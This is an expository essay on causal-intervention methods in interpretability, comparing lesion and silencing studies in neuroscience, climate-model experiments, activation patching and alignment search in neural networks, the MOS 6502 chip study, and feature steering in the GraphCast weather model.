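Decoding a stimulus from brain signals doesn't establish which signals the stimulus affects. Suppose a brain rhythm X₂ has nothing to do with the stimulus S, and another signal is X₁ = S + X₂. The best decoder computes X₁ − X₂, which equals S exactly, so it gives X₂ as much weight as X₁ even though the stimulus has no effect on X₂. Decoders can also miss real effects. If the stimulus changes X₁ and X₁ in turn changes X₂, a decoder that has X₁ gains nothing from X₂.

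Encoding and decoding models are more informative together. If a measurement matters for encoding a stimulus but not for decoding it, the stimulus must affect that measurement indirectly, through the other measurements. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to scalp recordings of electrical activity from 18 people who either rested or planned an arm movement. The instruction to plan appeared to affect 8 to 14 Hz rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas directly, and higher areas such as the precuneus only through other regions.

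In a language model, the prompt is the stimulus and the answer is the response. If researchers choose at random which prompts include an instruction to deceive, any feature whose activity changes with the instruction is affected by it. But a feature that is more active before the model lies is only a possible cause of lying.

The rules assume that independences in the data reflect missing causal links, and exact copies violate this assumption. If two units always have the same value, a decoder can drop either one without loss, so we would wrongly conclude from the combined rule that neither affects the answer directly. Networks often store information redundantly, so I would trust this rule less for networks than for brain recordings.

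### Overriding the Pacific in a climate model

Climate scientists can't set the temperature of the Pacific, so they intervene in physical models. In 2013, Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie did this to explain why the Earth's surface had warmed so little since the late 1990s while greenhouse gases kept accumulating. They ran a climate model with the observed changes in greenhouse gases and other outside influences. They let the ocean evolve freely in one set of runs, and in another they made the surface temperature of the central and eastern tropical Pacific follow the observed departures from normal. This region covers only 8.2% of the Earth's surface.

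The free runs kept warming, but the runs with the observed Pacific levelled off. The two sets differed only in the Pacific, so in the model, a cool Pacific caused the slowdown. Global temperature in the runs with the observed Pacific also correlated with the real one at 0.97 from 1970 to 2012, but that alone would be weak evidence, because any two series with a warming trend correlate.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which replace the rule that computes it. Kosaka and Xie's intervention was soft, because the model added or removed heat until the water approached the observed temperature. In the real ocean that heat would have to come from somewhere, such as deeper water. The experiment also took the Pacific's cooling as given, so it didn't explain what caused it.

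Modellers can also switch off a feedback. To test whether clouds strengthen El Niño, they calculate the clouds' effect on radiation using clouds from a different time in another run. The average cloud cover stays realistic, but the clouds no longer respond to the current winds and temperatures. A 2016 experiment by Gaby Rädel and colleagues suggested that clouds at least double El Niño's variability. When Eleanor Middlemas and colleagues switched off the feedback in a different model in 2019, El Niño's rhythm slowed from a cycle of two to seven years to one lasting decades.

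Both results can be correct for the models they came from, but they can't both be true of the real Pacific. Researchers studying a neural network avoid this problem if they intervene on the network itself, but not if they experiment on a learned replacement for it.

### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Neuroscientists can intervene on the real system, but the rest of the brain reacts to the intervention. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested how much this matters. They chose two skills that survive the permanent destruction of a brain region, then silenced the same region temporarily.

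The first skill was pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Trained rats could still do this when researchers first tested them, 5 to 10 days after destroying their motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The drug reached a much smaller volume than the lesions had, yet the rats performed far worse and their paw movements lost their usual form. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it pressed the lever as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the skill in five other rats.

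The second skill was the song of zebra finches. A brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, the region that controls the song's timing. Five birds without Nif resumed singing two days after surgery, and their songs were almost unchanged. In five other birds, muscimol in Nif reduced the song to something like the babbling of young birds. Adults without HVC also babble like this.

This suggested that silencing Nif had disabled HVC. To check, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC activity dropped immediately and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Song returned to normal by the second day and HVC activity by the third. Relearning can't explain why the skills survived, because neither the rats nor the birds with lesions on both sides had practised between the lesions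 and the tests. In a simulation, HVC recovered when its neurons adjusted their thresholds to make up for the lost input, which is a plausible but unproven mechanism.

Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour currently depends on its activity but not on information from it, and instructive if it supplies information that the behaviour needs. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song. Silencing it shows that the song depends on it, but it would be wrong to conclude that Nif stores part of the song. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does).

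Lesions can also make an area seem less important than it is. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two areas that control rapid eye movements, one in the frontal lobe and one in the midbrain. Animals that lose either area recover quickly, while those that lose both have lasting deficits. Each area can therefore compensate for the loss of the other, so recovery after a single lesion doesn't mean that the lost area did nothing. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of stimulating neurons with light, says that any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture.

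### Testing patterns of activity

Silencing a region is a crude test of a macro-variable that consists of a pattern across many neurons. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues found a more precise test in 2014. They recorded about 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that moved a cursor by brain activity alone. A ten-dimensional space, often called the neural manifold, captured the usual patterns of joint activity. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that such patterns may look simple just because most laboratory tasks are simple.

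Sadtler and colleagues tested whether the manifold reflects a real constraint by changing how activity moved the cursor. In some sessions, the monkeys could regain control by associating patterns inside the manifold with new movements. In others, they needed patterns outside it. The monkeys usually learned the first kind of change within hours and had much more trouble with the second. The design avoids a common difficulty because, as *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out, the recorded neurons are the only input to the cursor and the experimenters know exactly how each one affects it. The constraint isn't permanent, since Emily Oby and colleagues showed in 2019 that monkeys can learn to produce new patterns over several days of gradual training.

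Earlier recordings of neural population activity in the hypothalamus of male mice had suggested that the intensity of an aggressive state corresponds to a position along a line attractor. If so, activity pushed along the line should stay near its new position, while activity pushed off the line should quickly return to it. Amit Vinograd and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024.

In a simple model, the effect of repeated stimulation accumulates along the line but barely accumulates across it. Suppose each pulse adds 1 to the activity in one of these directions, pulses come 20 seconds apart, and activity decays with a time constant of 100 seconds along the line and 5 seconds across it. After 20 seconds, 82% of a pulse's effect remains along the line (e^(−20/100)), but only 2% remains across it. Just after the fourth pulse, the activity is 1 + 0.82 + 0.67 + 0.55 = 3.04 along the line and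 about 1.02 across it.

Vinograd and colleagues imaged neurons in mice held in place as they watched other mice fight, and identified the cells that contributed most to each direction. They then used light to stimulate groups of about five of these cells. Pulses to the line's neurons added up and left lasting activity, while the effects of pulses to the other neurons faded quickly. The line's neurons also tended to excite one another, and the line was more stable in mice where these connections were stronger.

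This is better evidence than silencing the whole region would have been, because the theory predicted different outcomes for different patterns in the same tissue. But the mice couldn't attack, so the experiment supports the claim about how the activity behaves more directly than the claim that the activity makes mice aggressive.

### Ablation and activation patching

In a neural network, the simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the information in some activations. Researchers set the activations to zero, to their average over many texts, or to their values on another text chosen at random. The last option is similar to how the climate modellers replace current clouds with clouds from another time.

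Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but it can't easily show what the component contributes. Activation patching is more specific:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the activations. The next word should be "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which the names are changed so that "Mary" is no longer the right answer.
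3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of the component with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

If g is the network's preference for "Mary" over "John", the share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

For example, if g is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 3/4. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured recovery in GPT-2 Small, whose 144 attention heads move information between words. Patching three heads restored 96% of the behaviour on average, and patching 13 restored 97%.

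### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests a coarse model of the network's algorithm. Researchers choose a base input and a source input, copy the activations that supposedly represent a variable from the source run into the base run, and compute the rest of the base run. They make the same swap in the coarse model. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the coarse model give the same output.

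Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true half the time. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations represent the final answer, when they represent only r. After a swap, the researcher expects the source's final answer, but the network takes only r from the source and still computes "p and q" from the base.

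| Case | Share of pairs | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| r is true in the source | 8/16 | Yes, both are true |
| r is false in the source, and "p and q" has the same value in both inputs | 5/16 | Yes |
| r is false in the source, and "p and q" differs | 3/16 | No |

The second row follows because "p and q" is true a quarter of the time, so two random inputs give it the same value with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 10/16. In half of the remaining 6/16, r is false. The interchange accuracy is therefore 10/16 + 3/16 = 13/16, or 81%, although the hypothesis is wrong. Li and colleagues measured about 78% at a place in their network where this was apparently the problem.

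### Distributed alignment search

Often no set of units holds a variable by itself. Suppose two units store a + b and a − b. With a = 1 and b = 2 in the base, their values are (3, −1), and with a = 5 and b = 0 in the source, they are (5, 5). Copying the first unit's value from the source into the base gives (5, −1), which means a = 2 and b = 3 instead of the intended a = 5 and b = 2. To change only a, we have to convert the base's unit values into a and b, replace a with 5, and convert back, which gives (7, 3).

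Distributed alignment search learns this translation from data. Let R be a matrix that rotates the activations, and let D select the rotated coordinates that should hold the variable. The new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix. The square brackets contain the base's rotated coordinates with the selected ones replaced by the source's. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the search adjusts R over many such swaps to bring the network's answers closer to the coarse model's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

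### Finding where a hypothesis holds

Li and colleagues propose a way to learn more from an imperfect score. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, choose a candidate location for the variable, and test the inputs in pairs by swapping the activations at that location in both directions. They then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs agree, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

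In the logic task, this separated the inputs by whether "p and q" was true, which revealed the variable the hypothesis had left out. Repeating the procedure for "p and q" revealed p. This let Li and colleagues recover the network's algorithm and distinguish it from "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answers.

They also tested Gemma 2 2B, a small language model by Google, on lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs agreed with this hypothesis. It held mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed in the middle of the list. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs for which interchange accuracy was 98%.

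However, a high score within a group can be uninformative. In another test, Li and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was only 14%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the swap would succeed even if the copied activations held no information about language. Li and colleagues conclude that these activations don't represent language in general. Researchers who use the method should therefore separately score the pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change.

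### States that never occur naturally

Because researchers can set activations to any values, they can also create combinations that the network never produces. Suppose that two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and that the output is

y = n₁ + 5(n₁ − n₂)

The second term is always zero in normal use, so y also stays between 0 and 1.

| Intervention | n₁ | n₂ | y |
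|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set n₁ to zero | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Set n₁ to its average | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing n₁ lowers the output by 6, but 5 of this comes from a term that normally contributes nothing. Patching has the same problem. If both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching n₁ alone gives y = 6, a recovery of 600%, while patching n₂ alone gives −500%. Asiaee's recovery score clips values to the range 0–100%, so it would give 100% for n₁ and 0% for n₂. A researcher could easily conclude that only n₁ matters, although the two units are always equal.

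Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that such states are common. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They proved that swapping coordinates can produce a state outside the natural region for almost any shape of region except a box aligned with the axes. In real models, distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and adding the average difference between two classes all produced unnatural states.

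An intervention that moves activations outside the natural region can make a false hypothesis look right. In one example, a circuit chooses class A if any of three units is active. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For one of the B inputs, this activates only the third unit, which no natural input does. The circuit switches to A as predicted, but by a path it never normally uses. The same altered state could also produce a completely different answer in a context the experimenter might never test.

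Some unnatural states are harmless, for example if the later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a state is harmless depends on the claim being made, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still matter to someone who wants to know what an intermediate layer does.

A partial remedy is to penalize the search when altered activations lie far from natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. On artificial data, alignments that kept activations closer to natural ones also worked better on classes they weren't trained on. Staying close to natural activations makes hidden paths less likely but doesn't rule them out.

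*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, includes a more routine check. It computes how far a patched activation a lies from the average μ of natural ones, taking their covariance Σ into account:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Dividing by the covariance can expose a state such as (0, 1), where each value is normal but the combination is not. The default is to flag anything with D above 2, which is too strict for components with many units because D² averages d for natural data with d dimensions. For a component with 64 units, natural activations typically have a D of about 8, so the default would flag nearly all of them. It would be better to set the threshold using natural activations that were not used to compute μ and Σ.

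### How certain is the score?

Researchers usually report the average result of a few thousand interventions. Asiaee argues that such a number needs a confidence interval and an exact statement of which inputs and interventions it covers. If Y is the score of one intervention, between 0 and 1, the quantity of interest is its expected value over both. With n random interventions, the average is within

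√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of this value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 interventions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3 percentage points.

The formula is valid only if researchers fix n in advance. If they check results as they go and stop once the results look good, they need a wider margin, about 7 points in Asiaee's simplest version. A method that exploits the small variation between scores reduced the margin to about half a point for GPT-2 Small. With this method, 102 runs were enough to confirm that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour.

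The choice of interventions can matter far more than these margins. Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then compared it with the original while swapping activations between images. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Part of the drop may come from unnatural mixtures of two images, but we can't confirm this from the average alone. A claim of "99% fidelity" therefore means little without the chance of a swap. Asiaee also notes that a precise estimate doesn't establish that the simplified network captures the right causal structure.

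### A checklist for interventions

These experiments suggest four checks for a candidate such as a deception feature:

- Vary the strength of the intervention. In Otchy and colleagues' rats, larger injections had larger effects, and in the birds, HVC changed more when more of Nif was gone. For a network, researchers can increase a feature in small steps. According to Grant and colleagues, some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. An effect that appears only at such extremes says little about normal operation.
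- Test whether the effect is specific. Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song didn't change, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC. The equivalent for a feature is to change a random direction by the same amount, and to check that unrelated abilities survive. The size of the target matters too. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the trade-off between missing part of a region and silencing its neighbours, and researchers face the same choice when they decide how many units to patch.
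- Stay within the natural range. Researchers should compare the whole altered state with natural states, including how its units vary together, and repeat the experiment in several contexts. Copying all the units of a variable together, from a real run, is usually safer than setting one of them to zero.
- Look for compensation. Hu and colleagues report that later parts of a network can partly make up for an ablated attention head, and that the amount varies between inputs. They also describe an experiment on mice planning a movement. After researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. If turning off a deception feature has no effect, researchers should therefore turn off its likely substitutes at the same time before ruling it out.

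## Practising on systems where the answer is known

Even when researchers intervene carefully on a brain or a language model, they have no known answer to check the result against. They can instead test their method on a system whose variables are already known, and count the variables it finds, those it misses, and those it reports that do not exist. Earlier sections described such tests on simulated neurons and small networks, but their designers often built these systems to suit the method. A computer chip and an AI weather model are harder tests. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, and meteorologists have independent records of the storms that the weather model predicts.

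### A chip studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip, record every transistor and disable any of them. They used the start of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviours.

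The researchers knew what a good account of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The number in a register is a macro-variable of the transistors that hold it.

For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still produced its first picture.

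| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| Every game starts | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The processor's transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to follow the usual logic of lesion studies and label something a Donkey Kong transistor because its loss stops only that game. For example, a transistor might handle the carry between two particular digits. If Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts and Pitfall doesn't, the lesion stops only Donkey Kong, but another game could need the same carry.

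The lesion result is correct, since breaking the transistor does stop the game. Geiger and colleagues describe an ablation as a test of a coarse model with three variables: the input, the output, and a yes-or-no variable for the component. The Donkey Kong transistor fits such a model perfectly, but the model has no variable for an adder. Similarly, a researcher who ablates a feature and sees a language model stop lying has learned that the ablation affects lying, but not what the feature computes.

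The other methods also produced results that resembled findings in neuroscience. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, as neurons in the visual system might. But the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Granger causality correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. However, in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

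Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the chip's transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but everything on the chip keeps time with the clock, so finding the clock signal reveals little about how the chip calculates. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, but those results still didn't lead them to the registers or the adders.

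### Replies to the chip study

One objection to testing neuroscience methods on a chip is that brains are different. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are noisier, have far more connections and work in parallel, but they argue that the chip should be easier to understand because it is small, deterministic and fully accessible. This argument is only partly convincing, because a method that averages over many similar neurons could work on a brain and fail on a chip, where a single transistor can be vital. Language models are more like brains in this respect, since their features are usually spread over many units.

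Jonas and Kording also concede that their experiments were crude. The lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated one calculation over and over, and if they had started from the hypothesis that the chip contains adders, they could have looked for one. Researchers can do both with a language model, by writing prompts that differ in a single respect and by testing for a specific algorithm with interchange interventions. The study is therefore a stronger argument against exploring without a hypothesis than against intervening. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) takes up the study's recommendation, proposing that tinnitus researchers test their methods on fully known systems, even trivial ones.

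Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, attribute misleading results partly to the practice of breaking one part at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a person. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection and ten others, made almost no difference.

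To deal with such interactions, they removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, its average contribution over all possible orders of removal. Suppose that a network scores 100 if either neuron A or neuron B works, and 0 if neither does. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 100, so single lesions make both look useless. Removing the second neuron as well lowers the score to 0. Each neuron is the second to be removed in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant in the Space Invaders network was the most influential.

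Shapley values would help with features that can replace one another, but they don't solve the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor. A Shapley value is a share of the credit for a score, so it can show that an adder's transistors matter for Donkey Kong without showing that they perform addition.

### Using the chip as a benchmark

The chip is also useful for comparing methods that infer causal links from recordings. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) changed each transistor that had a distinct pattern of activity and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. This gave them the true causal links to check the methods against. In one stretch of the game, only about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs were causal.

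They then trained a transformer on half of the chip to recognize causal pairs from undisturbed recordings of Donkey Kong, and tested it on the other half. Its average precision was 0.48, compared with 0.13 for both correlation and Granger causality. Average precision is roughly the share of pairs flagged as causal that really are, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Without further training, the transformer scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

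On a more common measure, the area under the ROC curve, correlation scored 0.87 and the transformer 0.97. Correlation looks nearly as good on this measure because causal pairs are so rare. A method that wrongly flags 1% of the unrelated pairs produces about 357 false alarms, more than the number of real links, but its ROC curve hardly changes. A lie detector for a model that seldom lies could score very well for the same reason, even if most of its alarms were false.

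The known causal links also depended on timing. One transistor affected a large part of the chip at one moment and almost nothing at another. A single round of interventions, on a chip or a language model, can therefore miss links that are active at other times. The trained method also needs many known causal links from the same kind of system. Wang and Kording found that it did worse on simulated brain scans that differed strongly from those in its training data.

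### Finding cyclones in GraphCast

Weather models are closer to language models than the chip is, because training produces their internal variables. GraphCast, a model by Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 activations per point in each of 16 layers.

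MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, with 4,096 features of which 32 are active at each point. They then took maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, and tested how well each feature by itself predicted whether a point lay inside one. They scored the predictions with

F1 = 2 × (flagged points inside cyclones) / (all flagged points + all points inside cyclones)

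The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single unit scored 0.01. A feature would score 0.48 if, for example, a cyclone covered 10 points and the feature flagged 15, of which 6 were inside the cyclone. The best feature also followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021. Only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so the result gives some reassurance that sparse autoencoders can learn rare states. But cyclones are also violent, and a rare state with a fainter signature may be harder to find.

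The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 is partly due to the choice of concept. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of very moist air, the best single unit reached 0.30, which was competitive with the autoencoder features. For blocking, where a stationary weather system diverts others for days, no feature scored above 0.1. A probe that combined all 512 units would also have been a stronger baseline than any single unit.

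As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features still followed daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data do. The most active features responded mainly to fixed regions of the globe, whereas those from the trained model looked more like weather. They made this comparison by eye, so it is weaker evidence than a cyclone score for the random network would have been.

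The control matters for one of MacMillan and Ouellette's more surprising observations. Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast doesn't receive as an input. The model may infer the ice from other variables, but anything that follows the seasons will correlate with sea ice. A better test would check whether the features are also unusual in years with unusually little ice. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, but hope that such features will lead to new physics. For that, Hu and colleagues recommend treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world, and testing it on evidence that doesn't come from the model.

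### Strengthening a hurricane

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the feature's activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each six-hour step of a ten-day forecast of Ida. They left the rest of the layer unchanged, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure in the storm, and smaller factors gave the opposite. The storm kept roughly its usual path and weakened over land. Only the largest factor produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

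Physics provides a further check that has no obvious equivalent for language. Air circling the eye of a hurricane stays in its orbit because the pull towards the low pressure balances the outward forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, which dips towards the eye. Suppose the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 km from the eye. At Ida's latitude, f is about 0.00007 per second, so the right-hand side is 0.0535. If the wind rises to 60 metres per second, the right-hand side becomes 0.0762, and the slope of the pressure surface must increase by 42%. An intervention that changed the wind alone would violate the equation. Moderate changes to the feature altered wind and pressure together, as the equation requires.

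This balance makes it less likely that the intervention changed the output through an unnatural path. But MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the later layers may be correcting disturbances. If GraphCast turns almost any intervention into plausible weather, the balance comes from those layers and is weak evidence about the feature. Intervening on other features and random directions for comparison can help distinguish these explanations.

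### Features that follow the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features don't correspond to any weather. MacMillan and Ouellette noticed that these features follow the model's mesh, where some points have more and longer connections than others. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, defined these grid-locked features precisely. They rotated the weather around the globe by up to 270 degrees and checked whether each feature moved with it. Six features clearly stayed on the same points of the mesh.

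Setting one of the grid-locked features to zero raised the error of the two-day global forecast by 19%, measured by the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up. Many of the other grid-locked features mattered less, and removing a different feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. A feature can therefore matter a great deal for the forecast without having a physical meaning, and someone who kept only the interpretable features would miss it.

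The feature might play a permissive role, like the region Nif in the zebra finches. It is active at the same points regardless of the weather, so later layers always received it during training, and setting it to zero puts them in a state that does not normally occur. Replacing it with its average at each point would show whether those layers depend on the information in its variations or only on its presence.

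### Choosing the scaling afterwards

Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's known tendency to underestimate how quickly some cyclones intensify. For seven such storms, they amplified a feature associated with either convection (rising warm, moist air) or vorticity (the rotation of the air), then compared the storm's lowest pressure in the forecast with that in a reanalysis. They report a median error reduction of 51% with the convection feature and 42% with the vorticity feature.

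These figures use the scaling that turned out best for each storm, which a forecaster couldn't know beforehand. The best factor for convection was 1.25 for Typhoon Haiyan and 3 for Hurricane Michael. With a factor of 3, Haiyan's error would have been more than five times that of the unmodified forecast. Gu and Last therefore repeated the test, choosing each storm's factor using the other six. They also tested ordinary bias correction, which adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast. The table gives median errors in hectopascals (hPa).

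| Method | Best factor for each storm | Factor chosen from the other storms |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified forecast | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bias correction | – | 2.3 |

The convection feature's benefit disappears, but the vorticity feature's is unchanged because a factor of 3 was chosen for every storm. Bias correction does slightly better than scaling either feature, without changing the model's internals, but it corrects only the reported pressure and not the rest of the forecast. In a separate test, Gu and Last doubled a group of three convection features for each of five Southern Hemisphere storms, and the error fell for four of the five. Convection features may therefore be useful when amplified by a modest, fixed amount.

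Even a perfect score here would not mean a perfect forecast, because the reanalysis is too coarse to resolve the centre of a storm. The lowest pressures in the reanalysis are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

The evidence that the features affect the storm is better than the evidence that they improve forecasts. Resetting the convection feature to its normal level for calm weather removed a median of 2.5 hPa of deepening, and resetting the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. Resetting three control features removed less than 0.1 hPa. However, Gu and Last matched the controls by how often they are active worldwide. Inside the storms, the controls reached only about 2% of the convection group's level, so there was little to remove. Changes of the same size in random directions are a stricter control, but Gu and Last used these only for the convection group.

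### One cyclone across several features

All of these experiments rely on features from a single autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on GraphCast's middle layer, changing only the random seed, and compared them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best feature's F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so in some of the autoencoders no single feature is clearly "the" cyclone feature.

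They also looked at how features relate to three attributes of a storm: its position, its intensity and the pattern of pressure around it. To measure how widely an attribute spreads, they calculated an effective number of features from the scores x:

N = (Σx)² / Σx²

N is 1 if one feature has all of the score, and 4 if four features share it equally. In one dictionary, the four best features for position scored 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, which gives N = 1.055²/0.362, or about 3.1. Over the whole dictionary, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity.

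In all five dictionaries, each attribute involved several features, and position and pressure shared some of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that this organisation recurs even though the individual features change. The claim is plausible but fairly loose. Among the four best features, N for the pressure pattern ranged from 1.2 to 2.9, which covers much of the possible range. Cyclones are areas of low pressure, so almost any description of them would show some overlap between position and pressure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and repeating the measurement on an untrained GraphCast would be useful.

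They also found that the leading feature best matched the cyclone's current position in the early layers, but from the eighth layer on, it better matched the position six hours later. A researcher who compared the feature in these later layers only with current maps would call it a slightly inaccurate cyclone detector, when it is closer to a forecast. The comparison doesn't show that GraphCast uses the feature, because showing that would require an intervention.

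Atmospheric rivers are a second case. Liu and colleagues report that *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found features that track the rivers' intensity and persist through the model's layers. However, most of this research is on GraphCast, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that few researchers have yet applied such methods to weather models.

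### Tracing El Niño through an emulator

Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, used activation patching to trace the influence of El Niño in ACE2-ERA5, an emulator of the atmosphere. They ran it for 120 days with the sea temperatures of an El Niño and again with those of a La Niña. They copied the output of one part of the network from the El Niño run into the La Niña run and measured how much of the two runs' difference in tropical air temperature this reproduced.

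| Copied output | Share of the difference reproduced |
|---|---|
| Shortcut from the input directly to the final decoder | 55% |
| Encoder, which feeds the eight processing blocks | 38% |
| One component of the last processing block | 46% |

The shares add up to 139% because they overlap. A signal that passes through the encoder and then the last block counts towards both shares. If the whole effect took that route, copying either output would reproduce 100% of it, and the shares would total 200%. We therefore can't use these percentages to divide the effect among separate parts of the emulator. Because the experiment supplied El Niño as an input, it traces the route by which warm water affects the air, but it doesn't show that the emulator has its own variable for El Niño.

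In other experiments, Pantiukhin and colleagues scaled down groups of weights and recorded how the forecast changed across regions and variables. In ACE2-ERA5, the patterns of change were consistent enough to identify all 28 groups on new dates. As a control, they made random changes of the same size to the weights, which also produced patterns that repeated from date to date. A consistent response to an intervention is therefore not evidence that a group of weights represents a physical process.

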